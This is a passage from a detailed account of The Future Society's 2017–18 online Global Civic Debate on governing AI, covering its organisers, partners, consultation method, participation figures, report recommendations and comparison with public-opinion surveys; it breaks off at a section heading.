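# The Future Society's Global Civic Debate on AI Governance, 2017–18

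## Who ran the debate and what it asked

The Global Civic Debate on Governing the Rise of Artificial Intelligence was an online consultation about how societies should govern AI. The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, ran it from 7 September 2017 to 31 March 2018 in English, French, Chinese, Japanese and Russian. Anyone could join, write proposals and vote on other people's. In September 2018, the organisers published a report condensing the material, *A Global Civic Debate on Governing the Rise of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). It contains seven "key insights" and four groups of recommendations. One recommendation was to create an Intergovernmental Panel on AI, a body of scientists that would assess the technology for governments, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate. The account that follows is based mainly on the report's executive summary.

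### The organisers and the state of AI policy

The debate was a project of The Future Society's AI Initiative, with Arohi Jain as project manager. The Future Society set up the Initiative in 2015 as a programme that brought Harvard students, researchers and alumni together with business people to work on the effects of AI. Cyrus Hodes co-founded and directed it. Nicolas Miailhe had founded The Future Society in 2014 and, according to his AI Commons profile, *Nicolas Miailhe*, "incubated" it at the Harvard Kennedy School. By 2016 he was the organisation's president and a senior fellow at the school (The Harvard Crimson, 2016).

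Harvard's own support for the debate is less clear. The announcement of a campus event in October 2017, RCC Harvard's *Civic Debate on the Policy Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), contains the phrase "a HKS initiative from The Future Society", where HKS is the Harvard Kennedy School. But the executive summary does not list the school among the partners. The phrase probably reflects where The Future Society was based, and is weak evidence that the university sponsored the debate.

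Few governments had an AI policy when the debate opened. Shortly before the European Commission's AI strategy, expected in April 2018, the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament wrote in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* that "only a few governments and parliaments" had begun to gather information and work on rules. China was ahead of most. In *AI Ethics* (2018), a speaker at a session of the Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations conference, dated China's "new generation" AI policy to 2017. Some politicians already talked of a race. In undated slides hosted by the French reinsurer SCOR, Miailhe quoted Vladimir Putin's remark of September 2017 that the leading nation in AI would rule the world.

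Ethical principles were easier to find than laws, and specialists had written most of them. JSAI, the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, issued ethical guidelines in February 2017. It referred readers to two foreign documents: *Ethically Aligned Design*, which the engineers' association IEEE had released in December 2016, and the Asilomar principles of the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with dangers from powerful technologies. All three bodies became partners in the debate, through which The Future Society opened to the public a conversation that experts had started.

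### What the organisers wanted from it

The debate began with a webinar on 7 September 2017. Hodes spoke there with Kay Firth-Butterfield of IEEE's ethics initiative and Frank Escoubes of Bluenove, the French firm that supplied the discussion platform. The announcement, IEEE CIS's *Part 1* (2017), described a six-month campaign that would end in "actionable policy tools" for governments. *Governing the rise of Artificial Intelligence*, a notice on the African futures research website Foresight For Development, gives a closing date of 31 March 2018, which made the campaign nearly seven months long.

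Hodes explained the purpose at more length in The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week* while the debate was in progress. He wanted policymakers to hear from civil society, academia and people working in industry. He also wanted to "confront and align value systems" across the United States, Europe, China, Japan, Russia and other places, because he saw AI as a global phenomenon that needed global coordination. A report would then go to government bodies in France, Britain, Germany, Japan, China, the United States and the United Arab Emirates, and to the European Union and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that develops policy standards.

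To carry people's views to officials, the organisers needed participants with something to say and staff who would report it faithfully. Comparing value systems was harder, because it required enough participants from each country and a record of which views came from where. According to the executive summary, this comparison mattered to The Future Society because good governance of AI had to separate the rules that could vary between cultures from those that had to be universal.

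Influence on policy depended on the recipients. Hodes said the organisers had been working closely with governments, parliaments and international organisations, and had already shown interim summaries at the UN in Geneva and the OECD in Paris. He did not mention any promise from them to respond. When The Innovator asked for his measures of success, he gave the number and diversity of participants and what citizens learned, for which he cited hours of reading and page views. He did not include policy influence. Both of his measures describe activity on the platform, so an exercise could do well on each without affecting any law or strategy.

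### Themes and questions

The organisers divided the discussion into themes. One bore the title "Re-inventing Man & Machine Relationship", with "Rights, Ethics & Bias" beneath it, and Foresight For Development reproduced its text. The organisers put three questions to participants under this heading:

- People spend more and more time with machines such as smartphones and form bonds with them. Can such a bond lead to "greater human empowerment"?
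- People increasingly rely on "black boxed" machines, meaning systems whose inner workings they cannot inspect, for tasks that humans used to perform. How can developers build ethical principles into the design and operation of these systems?
- All humans have cognitive biases, and an algorithm that makes predictions from human data can amplify them. How can developers create an AI system that is free of bias or corrects it?

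The wording of the questions steers the answers somewhat. The second and third are about how to do something, which assumes that it is possible and worth doing. Someone who thought a court should never use a black-boxed system, however well designed, would have had to dispute the question's premise. Participants could do that in an open forum, but such prompts are likely to draw more suggestions for improving AI systems than arguments against using them. That matters when reading a report whose recommendations are mostly about how to govern AI well.

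A second theme was "Imaginaries of AI", meaning shared pictures of what AI is and where it leads, many of which come from films. The Future Society held that these pictures affect public perception and, through it, governance. The theme had its own hashtag, and the organisers planned to follow it by working with scriptwriters and producers on more balanced depictions.

Hodes gave The Innovator a longer list of subjects that participants could discuss: what was driving AI, who the main actors were, and AI's implications for employment, security, warfare, healthcare, transport and regulation. These subjects were not the titles of further themes.

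Offline events used looser prompts. The Harvard event of 18 October 2017 aimed to "inspire debate among the Spanish community at Harvard". According to RCC Harvard's announcement, the hosts planned to ask the audience general questions about how AI would affect their lives. Such answers are hard to compare with a written proposal on algorithmic bias, though both could be used in the same report.

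The organisers also had their own ideas about AI. In slides hosted by SCOR, which open with the address of the debate platform, Miailhe presented AI as a combination of big data, machine learning and cloud supercomputing. Under its first insight, the report gives a similar "functional definition" of AI as "big data driven, machine learning algorithm-centric" systems "powered by supercomputing". The similarity suggests a common origin, but the slides are undated, so it is unclear whether the definition began with the organisers or came out of the discussion.

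### The partners and Bluenove's part

In the executive summary The Future Society names 17 partners, without describing what each contributed. They fall into roughly six kinds.

| Kind | Partners |
|---|---|
| Platform firm | Bluenove |
| Regulators and public councils | CNIL, the French data protection authority; CNNum, the French government's advisory council on digital matters |
| Professional societies | IEEE; the ethics committee of JSAI |
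| Research centres, foundations and associations | Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and CFI (Centre for the Future of Intelligence), both at Cambridge; Future of Life Institute; Nesta, a British innovation foundation; GCSP (Geneva Centre for Security Policy); The Millennium Project and World Future Society, both American futures-research organisations |
| Media | *Les Echos*, a French business daily; *Usbek & Rica*, a French magazine about the future |
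| Industry | H5, an American legal-technology firm; Cap Digital, a French association of digital businesses; Tencent Research Institute, part of the Chinese internet company Tencent |

Six of the 17 partners are French. China and Japan have one each, and Russia has none, although Russian was a working language and Russian values were among those Hodes hoped to compare. This matters because Hodes credited the partners with the range of people who had joined, so the list also roughly shows where the organisers looked for participants.

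Bluenove's role is the most clearly documented. It provided Assembl, the online platform that hosted the discussion, and the method for running a debate on it in phases. The software is open source and grew out of a partnership with MIT in a research programme funded by the European Commission. Debates using this method usually lasted six to ten weeks, according to the introduction to an interview with Bluenove's founder, Escoubes (2018), in *The Role of (Augmented) Collective Intelligence for Municipal Governance*. The Global Civic Debate lasted about three times the upper figure. Miailhe and Jain conducted the interview while the debate was running, so it shows how the organisers and their supplier understood the method but is not an independent assessment of it.

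### Consultation and deliberation

In a consultation, an organiser asks people for their views and decides what to do with those views. Deliberation requires more of participants, who receive information, hear reasons from people who disagree, and form a considered view. A consultation may or may not include deliberation.

The Global Civic Debate relied on self-selection, since its platform was open to everyone. People who choose to take part in a debate tend to have more interest in the subject, or more time for it, than others do. Under random selection, the organiser instead draws names by lot, usually balancing the group by age, sex, region and similar traits so that it resembles the wider public.

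Escoubes nevertheless described the method as "deliberative democracy", meaning that it aimed at the quality of ideas. He contrasted it with participatory democracy, which in his view depends on the number of people who take part. Researchers often distinguish the two differently. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* classes crowdsourced policymaking, often on civic-technology platforms, as participatory, and this fairly describes what happened on Assembl. An MIT thesis, *Dialogue to Decision*, defines deliberative assemblies as representative samples of citizens who learn and discuss with the help of facilitators. The debate had facilitators and discussion threads but no representative sample, so on this stricter definition it was an open consultation with some deliberative features.

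### Missions Publiques

The record from 2017 and 2018 does not support descriptions of the debate that name Missions Publiques, a French company that organises citizen participation, as a co-organiser. The company is not among the 17 partners. The Future Society launched the report, *A Global Civic Debate on Governing the Rise of Artificial Intelligence*, at the European Parliament on 26 September 2018. In its invitation to the launch, it wrote that it had "coordinated" the consultation and mentioned no co-organiser. *The Future of AI Governance*, Diplomatic Courier's review of the report two weeks later, credits only The Future Society.

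Missions Publiques was busy with its own debate, about the future of the internet. Its founder presented the plan in Geneva in December 2017, in a session transcribed as *Towards a Global Citizens Debate on the Digital Future* (2017). The company wanted ordinary citizens to meet face to face for at least a full day, and one of its staff specialised in random selection. The founder argued that such a debate "cannot happen on the web", because a platform would exclude people who cannot read and because users of French platforms spent under five minutes giving an opinion. This would be an odd claim from a co-organiser of the AI debate, which was held online and was then in its fourth month. The company's proposal for a related session, *Towards a global initiative on the digital future* (2017), lists collaborators from the association Savoir Devenir, the Council of Europe and a Berlin research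 centre, but nobody from The Future Society.

The most likely explanation is that people confused the "Global Citizens Debate" with the "Global Civic Debate", since both were about digital technology and had French organisers. Missions Publiques reports in *A Coalition for Inclusive AI* that it launched a coalition on AI governance with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab in February 2025, and a reader who knows of that work might assume it began earlier. Missions Publiques may have helped informally in 2017, but it has no documented role, and The Future Society should have the credit and the responsibility for organising the debate.

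## How comments became recommendations, and who took part

Bluenove's method for running a discussion on Assembl has four phases, beginning with open questions and ending with a vote on a short list of proposals. Staff sort and summarise the contributions along the way, so their choices affect what is on the list.

### The four phases

The introduction to the interview with Escoubes describes the method in general terms. Organisers first draw a map of the themes. Participants then go through these phases:

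1. Sense-making: participants answer open questions on a simple multilingual page. They can also read other people's proposals and vote on them.
2. Ideation: the site adds a forum, where participants discuss specific issues at length.
3. Exploration: participants see a subject as a choice between two opposed positions. This is meant to deepen the discussion and narrow the range of opinion.
4. Prioritization: participants receive voting tokens and spend them on propositions drawn from the earlier phases. The propositions with the most tokens become the final proposals.

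The French version, *Le rôle de l'intelligence collective augmentée dans la gouvernance municipale* (2018), uses different names for three of the phases (Inspiration, Divergence and Convergence) and keeps Exploration. These names make it clearer that the community is meant to produce as many ideas as it can and then cut them down.

Starting with open questions has a clear advantage over starting with the token vote, which would only show how people rank the organiser's own ideas. The two-sided choice is harder to defend, because the answers to many questions about AI depend on the case, and a participant who thinks so may find that neither side fits.

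### What the staff do

The method gives staff four roles. Harvesters pick out the main ideas in a conversation and sort them into categories. Synthesizers write regular summaries and the final overview. Facilitators look after the community, and knowledge managers check facts. Bluenove's *Massive collective intelligence platform*, an undated page about Assembl, calls facilitators "community managers" and says they also identify the groups the debate should reach. It says knowledge managers also supply information to stimulate discussion.

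Hodes told The Innovator in January 2018 that the AI debate had a team with all four roles. He did not say how large the team was or which languages its members could read.

According to the introduction to the Escoubes interview, Assembl already used automated techniques for translation and for part of the harvester's job. Bluenove also describes an algorithm, developed with the French computing research institute Inria, that classifies messages automatically, though humans make the final decision. Bluenove's page lists the AI debate as a past project, so the algorithm may be newer than the debate.

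### One comment, from posting to recommendation

In an invented example, a participant in Lyon answers the organisers' question about "black boxed" machines. The participant writes that if an algorithm refuses someone a loan, the bank should have to explain why, and the applicant should be able to appeal to a human.

During sense-making, other people read the comment and a few vote for it. A harvester then files it under "transparency", which covers the comment's demand for an explanation but not its demand for an appeal. The full comment stays on the site, but the synthesizer will see it as an item about transparency.

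In the forum, a facilitator invites some people who work in banking. One of them objects that applicants will game the algorithm once they know how it works. A knowledge manager posts a summary of the law on automated decisions. Both staff members have influenced the discussion, the facilitator by choosing whom to invite and the knowledge manager by choosing which facts to post. The synthesizer then summarizes this thread and several others in one sentence, writing that participants want AI systems to be easier to explain.

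For the exploration phase, someone turns that sentence into a two-sided question about whether the law should require explanations or companies should follow voluntary standards. The question leaves out the appeal to a human, so participants can no longer choose it. In the last phase, the proposal on explanations receives enough tokens, and the organisers recommend more funding for research on explainable AI.

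The participant from Lyon could fairly complain that half of the comment is missing, although nobody acted in bad faith. Some loss is unavoidable when a few pages represent more than a thousand proposals. Participants write the comments and cast the votes, but staff do most of the work in between, and an idea can be lost at that stage even if nobody voted against it.

The real executive summary contains a similar phrase, "greater resources dedicated to explainability", but does not give the number of comments that led to it. Diplomatic Courier's review of the report mentions a suggestion for a global ethics committee that would act as a "watchdog" over companies, but the executive summary does not list it among its recommendations. Perhaps few participants supported it, or the organisers preferred other ideas. The summary gives no vote totals for individual proposals, which would help settle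 the question.

Participants had some chance to object while the debate was running. Hodes said the team regularly published interim syntheses, and the organisers sent 21 newsletters. But few people would check a summary by hand against hundreds of comments in five languages. Bluenove later worked on this problem with an update to Assembl in early 2021, which was meant to let participants verify the analysis, according to ActuIA, a French news site about AI. The problem remains common elsewhere. *Using AI after a participatory process finishes*, a guide from People Powered, which promotes participatory democracy, warns that many AI tools for summarising results are visible only to administrators.

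### Did the debate use all four phases?

There is good evidence for two of the phases. The questions that Foresight For Development reproduced are open-ended, as in sense-making. Hodes said in January 2018 that the debate was in its second phase, and he mentioned discussion threads, which fit ideation. By then the debate had been running for about four months and had less than three left.

No available source shows that exploration or prioritization took place. The executive summary does not describe any phases, and it mentions votes but no tokens. It is also inconsistent about who made the recommendations. The Future Society first writes that "we synthesized these insights and developed recommendations", but elsewhere that "the debate community" put them forward. It also calls one of them, a centre for applying AI to the UN's development goals, "our proposal". The community can claim a large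 part in choosing the recommendations if there was a token vote, but otherwise the staff probably chose them from their own summaries.

### How many people took part

The executive summary gives totals for the whole debate, and Hodes gave some interim ones in January.

| Measure | January 2018 | Whole debate |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | over 400 | 2,200 |
| Writers | not given | 702 |
| Written proposals | not given | 1,291 |
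| Votes | not given | 2,074 |
| Contributions | almost 2,500 | more than 3,300 |
| Learning hours | almost 800 | 2,525 |
| Page views | over 28,000 | 70,390 |

The organisers also held 21 online and offline events and reported that their social media hashtags "reached over 5,5 Million". That figure presumably measures how many people could have seen a post, so it doesn't show how many took part.

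The summary does not define "contributions", but proposals and votes add up to 3,365, which matches "more than 3,300". If that is the definition, about 62% of the contributions were votes, and the other 1,291 were written proposals, or about six a day across five languages.

Of the 2,200 participants, 702 (32%) wrote something, averaging 1.8 proposals each. The rest voted, read or attended an event. Proposals received an average of 1.6 votes each, so if some attracted dozens, many others had one or none. The staff therefore could not have relied on votes to rank most of the proposals and would have had to use their own judgement.

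Learning time comes to an average of about 69 minutes per participant over seven months. This is probably too high, because in January Hodes attributed the hours to "visitors to our platform", some of whom may never have joined the debate. A few keen readers could also account for much of the time.

### What changed after January

Between January and the end of March, the number of participants rose more than fivefold, while contributions rose by only about a third. In January there had been about six contributions per participant. Even if earlier members contributed nothing more, the roughly 1,800 people who joined later added fewer than 900 contributions, or about half a contribution each.

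The newcomers may have mostly read rather than posted. Page views rose to two and a half times the January figure and learning hours to more than three times, so activity on the site grew faster than contributions. The format may also have mattered, since writing a forum post takes more effort than clicking on someone else's proposal.

The organisers may also have changed how they counted participants. Hodes said the 400 "have made almost 2,500 contributions", which suggests that he was counting people who had written or voted. The final figure might include everyone who registered, or people who attended events. If so, the closest match to Hodes's 400 would be the 702 writers plus an unknown number of people who only voted. If only the writers are counted, the group grew by about three-quarters and averaged 4.8 contributions each, which is much less odd. The meaning of "contributions" could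 have changed too, because Hodes described the January total as "including votes and proposals", and it may have included other things.

The most likely explanation seems to be that the way participants were counted changed and that many newcomers only read. Some of the growth was certainly real, because there were more writers at the end than participants of any kind in January. Around 300 people must therefore have joined and written something in the last months. Bluenove's page also gives a figure of more than 2,200 people, but the firm ran the platform, so this is probably the same count and not independent confirmation.

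Any token vote in the final months must have been small, unless the organisers counted tokens separately, and it may not have happened at all. Fewer than 900 contributions of any kind came after the January count, and the 2,074 votes recorded for the entire debate are fewer than the 2,200 participants would have cast by spending one token each.

### Who the participants were

Very little is known about who took part. Hodes mentioned participants from "a range of countries such as US, China and Japan", and the executive summary describes the debate's reach as "From China, US, Europe and Russia". Neither source gives a number for any country. There is no count by language either, although the platform handled five languages and could presumably have produced one. Proposals were probably split unevenly, with a large share in English or French and much smaller shares in the other languages. In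 that case, the Russian or Japanese discussion could have consisted of a few dozen comments, compared with about 260 proposals per language under an even split.

Hodes listed the participants' occupations as academics, experts, citizens, scholars, business people and policymakers, without giving the proportion in each group. "Citizens" could describe everyone on the list. The published figures do not cover age, sex, education or income.

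The organisers advertised through partners such as IEEE, whose members are mostly engineers, and held at least one event at Harvard. People with degrees and a professional interest in technology were therefore probably over-represented, though a breakdown of participants by occupation could show otherwise.

The missing breakdown by country most affects the comparison of value systems that Hodes hoped for. The staff may have been able to see that, say, Chinese and French participants disagreed about privacy, but a reader of the executive summary cannot check such a difference or tell how many people it is based on.

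### Online or face to face

At the Internet Governance Forum in December 2017, the founder of Missions Publiques rejected the web as a place for a citizens' debate on the future of the internet. The founder did not mention the AI debate, but the objections, about who can use a website and how briefly they stay, apply to any online debate. The founder also wanted to hear from people without a connection, not only from the most active internet users.

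In 2015, before the Paris climate conference, Missions Publiques organised face-to-face meetings in 76 countries. Participants received information in advance, spent a day in discussion with no experts in the room, and then answered the same questions in every country. In Mauritania they met in a traditional tent, and about a third of them were illiterate. For people who could not read, and so could not have taken part in a text-based forum, the organisers could provide recordings to play on a phone.

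The point about time is weaker as evidence. The founder gave no source for the five-minute figure for French platforms, and the AI debate's average of up to 69 minutes is far higher, though still well short of the full day the founder called for. The debate's total of 2,525 learning hours would give about 316 people one eight-hour day each.

Meetings also have drawbacks. People at the same session pointed out that some governments would not permit such a debate, and one group asked whether young people might need another way to take part. Standard questions leave less room for proposals the organisers had not thought of, though they make answers easy to compare between countries.

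Escoubes argued for online debate because he thought collective intelligence required "tens or hundreds of thousands of people", whose different perspectives would combine into better policy. Like the founder of Missions Publiques, he regarded citizens as experts on their own lives. He also wanted to hear from charities, pressure groups and industry bodies, which are deliberately excluded from meetings of ordinary citizens.

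He said that getting a wide range of people to take part was the greatest challenge, and that online consultations had "significant entry barriers". They needed interviews, workshops and meetings alongside them, so an organiser should plan for both from the start. Participants might also need some education before they could contribute usefully. He and his critic largely agreed on these points, but they still disagreed about whether the website or the meeting should be central, and each man's firm sold the format he preferred.

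The AI debate combined online and offline participation to some extent, but the executive summary does not specify how many of the 21 events were offline or how many people attended. The documented events would have done little to lower the web's barriers to entry. IEEE CIS announced a series of three webinars, which require an internet connection, and RCC Harvard hosted an event for people at a university. The debate also had only 2,200 participants, far below the scale that Escoubes gave as the reason for going online and that was supposed to make up for those barriers.

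Better software has since weakened one part of the objection. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, argues that AI summaries now let tens of thousands of people take part while keeping the structure of small-group discussion. It expects this to make deliberation more representative, since citizens' assemblies have usually had only tens or hundreds of members. But if participants choose themselves, a group of 50,000 can be as unlike the public as a group of 2,200, and someone would still need to invite the people in the Mauritanian tent.

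## What the report concluded, and how far it shows public opinion

The Future Society launched the report at the European Parliament on 26 September 2018 in partnership with Marietje Schaake, a Dutch member of the Parliament. The programme in its invitation began with a workshop on machine learning and a session on the "Imaginaries of AI" theme. In the evening, Schaake and Miailhe were to give keynote speeches, followed by a panel on global governance. The invitation went to the European AI Alliance, a forum on AI policy run by the European Commission.

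### The seven insights

The Future Society begins by claiming that the prevailing notion of AI is obsolete. Experts have never agreed on a definition, and the public still thinks of the conscious machines in films. The organisers define AI in terms of big data, machine learning and supercomputing. They also call AI systems "socio-technical", meaning that the systems include the people and institutions around the software. This definition suited the technology that was spreading in 2018, but it leaves out simpler programs. For example, it excludes a welfare office's system that refuses claims using hand-written rules on an ordinary computer, though the people refused could have the same complaints as those refused by a machine-learning model.

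According to the executive summary, societies share no moral norms that could support a universal view of an AI-driven future, and their expectations will diverge, but building trust in AI is "a universal desire". The text under that heading shows only that the debate community valued trust. The suggested ways to build it are public forums, awareness campaigns, technical standards, certification and more work on explaining AI's decisions. The organisers wanted trust partly because people who lack it will not use AI regularly, and society will miss some of the benefits. The summary does not distinguish awareness campaigns, which can raise trust in a bad system, from strict certification, which gives people a reason to trust a good one.

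Two of the insights are hopeful. The organisers expected AI to bring a "step-change" in social progress by helping with scientific discovery, climate change and poverty, as long as there were suitable checks on it. Diplomatic Courier's review also mentions cheaper legal and medical services, which could reach people who now go without them.

The organisers also thought that blockchain might solve some of AI's problems. A blockchain is a shared record of transactions, copied across many computers so that nobody can change an entry unnoticed. The organisers thought it might protect personal data and give more developers access to data. "Smart contracts", programs that carry out an agreement automatically, might help govern AI development. The organisers admitted that most of these uses were untried. Blockchain is a surprisingly specific choice for one of only seven insights, and it may owe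 its place to the cryptocurrency boom that took place during the debate in late 2017.

On risk, The Future Society writes that the debate "took a clear stance" that governance matters. Good governance would protect values such as equality and transparency, and stop companies and countries from compromising on ethics to reach the market first. It would have to adapt as the technology changed and connect local rules with global ones.

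Another of the report's insights is that the AI community should take seriously people's anxieties about losing control over decisions, from personal schedules to autonomous weapons. Diplomatic Courier gives examples of how humans could stay responsible. Doctors would use an AI system's findings but reach their own conclusions, and AI could speed up a criminal investigation while humans made the legal decisions.

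The report's final insight is that AI makes people reconsider their identity and place in society. The executive summary links this to machines that may one day match or exceed human intelligence. In Diplomatic Courier's account, however, participants were asking what people would do with their lives if they no longer had to work. Participants may well have raised both questions, but the questions call for different responses, because a government can plan for changes in work without knowing whether superintelligence is possible.

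### The recommendations

The four groups of recommendations contain 15 proposals. One group asks governments to develop "decision intelligence", which means working out how particular actions lead to particular outcomes, revising that understanding as results come in, and finding people with the right skills for the problem. For example, a health ministry that wanted AI to sort patients by urgency would set out the effects it expected, consult doctors as well as engineers, and change the system if patients fared worse. The Future Society lists three ways to build this ability:

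- An Intergovernmental Panel on AI (IPAI): its regular assessments would give governments a solid base of facts for policy.
- An "AI4SDGs Center": this would use AI to track and advance the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which cover matters such as poverty, health and the environment. It would also apply the IPAI's advice in real projects.
- A move from "United States versus China" to "United States with China": the two countries would narrow the gap between their technical standards, business models and general outlook on AI.

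The panel fits this heading well, but cooperation between the United States and China is a diplomatic goal that has little to do with how a government makes decisions. The staff may therefore have collected the proposals before choosing the headings.

For global governance, the organisers mainly favoured what they called soft governance: international technical standards, ethical guidelines and codes of conduct that different cultures could adapt. They also wanted policymakers to use collective intelligence to consult many kinds of people, including artists from the film industry. They were more cautious about binding law, proposing only to "explore the need" for treaties, which might cover data, autonomous drones and lethal autonomous weapons, which can attack targets without human control. The executive summary does not call for a ban on such weapons, although it describes "significant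 fear" about removing humans from the chain of command.

The proposals on data aim to make it representative and secure. They include a global data exchange, blockchain to secure data at its source, public education about AI, and AI systems that detect and correct their own bias.

The remaining group of recommendations deals with unemployment. The Future Society recommends a detailed financial model to estimate whether different countries could afford to redesign their social safety nets, and over what period. Workers, unions, employers and governments would invest together in lifelong training, and national education programmes would teach people to keep adapting. Local community service would complement paid work, and the public would come to value it more. The insights mention job losses only in passing, so readers of the summary do not learn why unemployment has its own group of recommendations.

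### Proposals that are hard to combine

The organisers wanted the data exchange to be independent, "market-driven" and regulated. A data market grows as more data is traded, but people worried about privacy usually want less of theirs traded. Regulation could reconcile these aims, for instance by requiring consent for each sale. But the summary does not explain who would own the exchange, whether people would be paid, or whether they could withdraw their data later. The proposal to educate citizens about AI is also partly meant to "boost data representation", which presumably means persuading more people to supply data.

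Blockchain can also conflict with European Union data protection law, which took effect in May 2018 and lets people demand the deletion of their personal data in some circumstances. A blockchain is useful largely because nobody can easily delete an entry. Engineers can avoid the conflict by storing the data elsewhere and putting only a reference to it on the blockchain. The blockchain then shows whether someone has altered the data, but does not keep the data private.

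The idea of AI that corrects its own bias also conflicts with the anxiety about loss of human control, because someone has to decide what counts as bias. A bank could aim for equal approval rates between two groups of loan applicants or for equal error rates, but it often cannot achieve both. If a system adjusts itself without a person openly making that choice, people lose the kind of decision that, according to the summary, they fear losing.

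### Whether the report shows what participants thought

The executive summary gives no vote totals, breakdown of participants or dissenting views, and neither does Diplomatic Courier's review. A reader therefore cannot tell whether most participants held an opinion or a synthesizer found it interesting in a handful of comments. The Future Society writes that the report covers the debate's main "tensions", but the summary names no proposal on which participants disagreed, although it is unlikely that all 702 writers supported the idea of a market in data.

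The organisers described their results inconsistently. They wrote that they had "curated" the insights, which fairly describes selection by staff, but "universal desire" and "clear stance" sound like the results of a count. Diplomatic Courier's reviewer seems to have read them that way, referring to "participants in the study" and to "data" from thousands of people.

An open consultation can publish how far its participants agreed. *Recursive Public*, a later online exercise on AI governance, involved over 1,000 people, whom the team recruited largely through personal networks. The team reported firm consensus, with a threshold of 70%, on 307 of 389 statements. These participants were also self-selected, so the figures describe only them.

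Several of the debate's recommendations also match projects that The Future Society was promoting. It lists both the IPAI and the AI4SDGs Center among its future work at the end of the summary. The recommendation to build collective intelligence into policymaking would create demand for exercises like the one it had just run with Bluenove. The Future Society was also developing a yearly roundtable on AI governance with the government of the United Arab Emirates, and held the first one in Dubai in February 2018, before the debate closed.

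Participants may have liked these ideas, and the organisers may have taken some of them from the debate. But without a measure of support, nobody can distinguish what participants recommended from what The Future Society already wanted. The IPAI proposal may have been a good one, but it is weak evidence that the public wanted such a panel.

### A survey from the same year

About ten weeks after the debate closed, the Center for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford University, surveyed American adults on many of the same subjects. According to Zhang and Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the polling firm YouGov interviewed 2,387 people between 6 and 14 June 2018 and kept 2,000 whose age, sex, race and education matched a sample from a large government survey. It then gave more weight to answers from groups that were still underrepresented. The researchers registered their analysis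 plan in advance so that they could not search the data for a striking result and report only that.

YouGov's respondents are also volunteers, but they sign up for surveys in general, and the firm corrects for known differences between them and the population. The debate's summary mentions no such correction.

| Subject | Position in the debate's report | US adults, June 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Governing AI | Governance has an important role | 82% agreed that AI or robots need careful management; 6% disagreed |
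| United States and China | The two should cooperate more | 48.5% agreed, even if the US gave up some advantages; 49.4% wanted more US investment in military AI |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | Explore the need for treaties | 58% thought managing this issue, described as a ban, very important; 20% somewhat important |
| Personal data | Secure it, and create a data exchange | 64% thought protecting data privacy very important |
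| Jobs | Training and new safety nets | 27% expected automation and AI to create more jobs than they eliminate; 49% did not |

Survey respondents and debate participants agreed that AI needs governing, but few people would argue for managing it carelessly. The survey answers about China are more informative. Among about 500 respondents who had read only a short introduction to the subject, roughly half supported cooperation and roughly half supported more military investment. Across the whole sample, answers to the two questions were almost uncorrelated (-0.05), so many Americans evidently saw no contradiction between the two policies. The debate's participants may have felt the same, but the summary reports only their support for cooperation.

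Zhang and Dafoe also asked whom people trusted to manage AI in the public interest. Only 29% had at least a fair amount of confidence in the United Nations, compared with 37% for intergovernmental research bodies such as CERN, the European physics laboratory. That is mildly encouraging for a panel of scientists, though Zhang and Dafoe did not ask about an IPAI. The difference also shows that answers about trust mean little unless the question specifies whom or what people are supposed to trust.

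The survey supports part of the claim that the public has an outdated picture of AI. When the researchers asked one group which technologies use AI, 64% chose social robots, but only 36% chose Google Search and 28% chose film and book recommendations. Films are one possible explanation, but Zhang and Dafoe suggest others, including inattentive respondents and people's tendency to stop calling a technology AI once it becomes ordinary.

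Their results also suggest roughly how self-selection might have affected the debate. Overall, 41% of Americans supported developing AI and 22% opposed it. Support was 57% among college graduates and 29% among people who had not gone beyond high school. It was 58% among people with computer science or programming experience and 31% among others. If the debate drew mainly on graduates and people working in technology, as its partners and events suggest, its participants were probably more hopeful about AI than the public, and even a perfect summary of their comments would have reflected that.

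A forum devoted to AI also cannot show how much people care about AI compared with other issues. In the survey, Americans rated harm from AI among the less likely and less damaging of 15 global risks over the next ten years. They were more worried about the long term. When asked about machines that could outperform a typical person at almost all economically relevant tasks, 34% expected the effect on humanity to be bad and 27% expected it to be good.

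The survey also has limits. Its respondents were all American, so it cannot test claims about global opinion. They could answer only the questions they were given, so they could not propose a data exchange or point out that a question missed the main problem. On average, respondents rated all 13 governance issues as at least somewhat important, which does little to help a government choose between them. About a quarter of those asked about jobs answered "don't know". Zhang and Dafoe call their findings "more suggestive than conclusive".

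### The case for collecting ideas

The organisers can fairly reply that they were looking for ideas rather than measuring opinion. Their invitation to the launch describes the result as "novel perspectives on the governance of AI", and Escoubes judged this kind of debate by the quality of its ideas. Majority support for a treaty on autonomous weapons would not make it better drafted. One participant who has worked in insurance might notice a flaw in an AI rule that 2,000 survey respondents, each with only a short time to answer, would miss.

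This is a good answer to the complaint that the participants did not resemble the public. It is a weaker defence of the summary, which gives few of the reasons readers need to judge its ideas. For example, it contains no argument for or against making the data exchange market-driven. Some of the proposals were also familiar. IEEE and JSAI had published ethical guidelines before the debate began, so a recommendation to work on such guidelines added little. The financial model for social safety nets is more distinctive, and a survey with fixed answers probably would not have produced it.

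Even good ideas could not supply the comparison of value systems across countries that Hodes wanted.

### Where opinion stands now

More recent multi-country surveys allow some of that comparison. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) covers 32 countries and finds nearly equal levels of excitement and nervousness about AI, often in the same people. Attitudes shifted suddenly between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT appeared, and have not changed much since. The debate's report also contained both hope and anxiety, but the summary does not show whether they came from the same participants or from opposing camps.

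The report predicted that expectations would diverge between societies, and this has held up well. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which combines several large surveys, describes Southeast Asian countries as the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their own governments to regulate it. North America and Europe are more sceptical.

The recommendation about the United States and China looks more difficult. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), a survey of 25 countries, found that more people trust their own country and the European Union to regulate AI than trust either the United States or China. Cooperation between the two might still reduce the danger of an arms race, but people elsewhere could be reluctant to accept rules the two had written together.

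## Later consultations on AI and what they owe to the debate

Several international consultations on AI have taken place since 2018, and The Future Society helped with some of them. The Global Civic Debate's influence on a later consultation is documented if an organiser cites the debate, the same people worked on both, or both used the same distinctive method. It is plausible if people had a clear route for passing on an idea but left no record of doing so, and unsupported if the two only share a subject or resemble each other in some other way.

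### The AI Civic Forum

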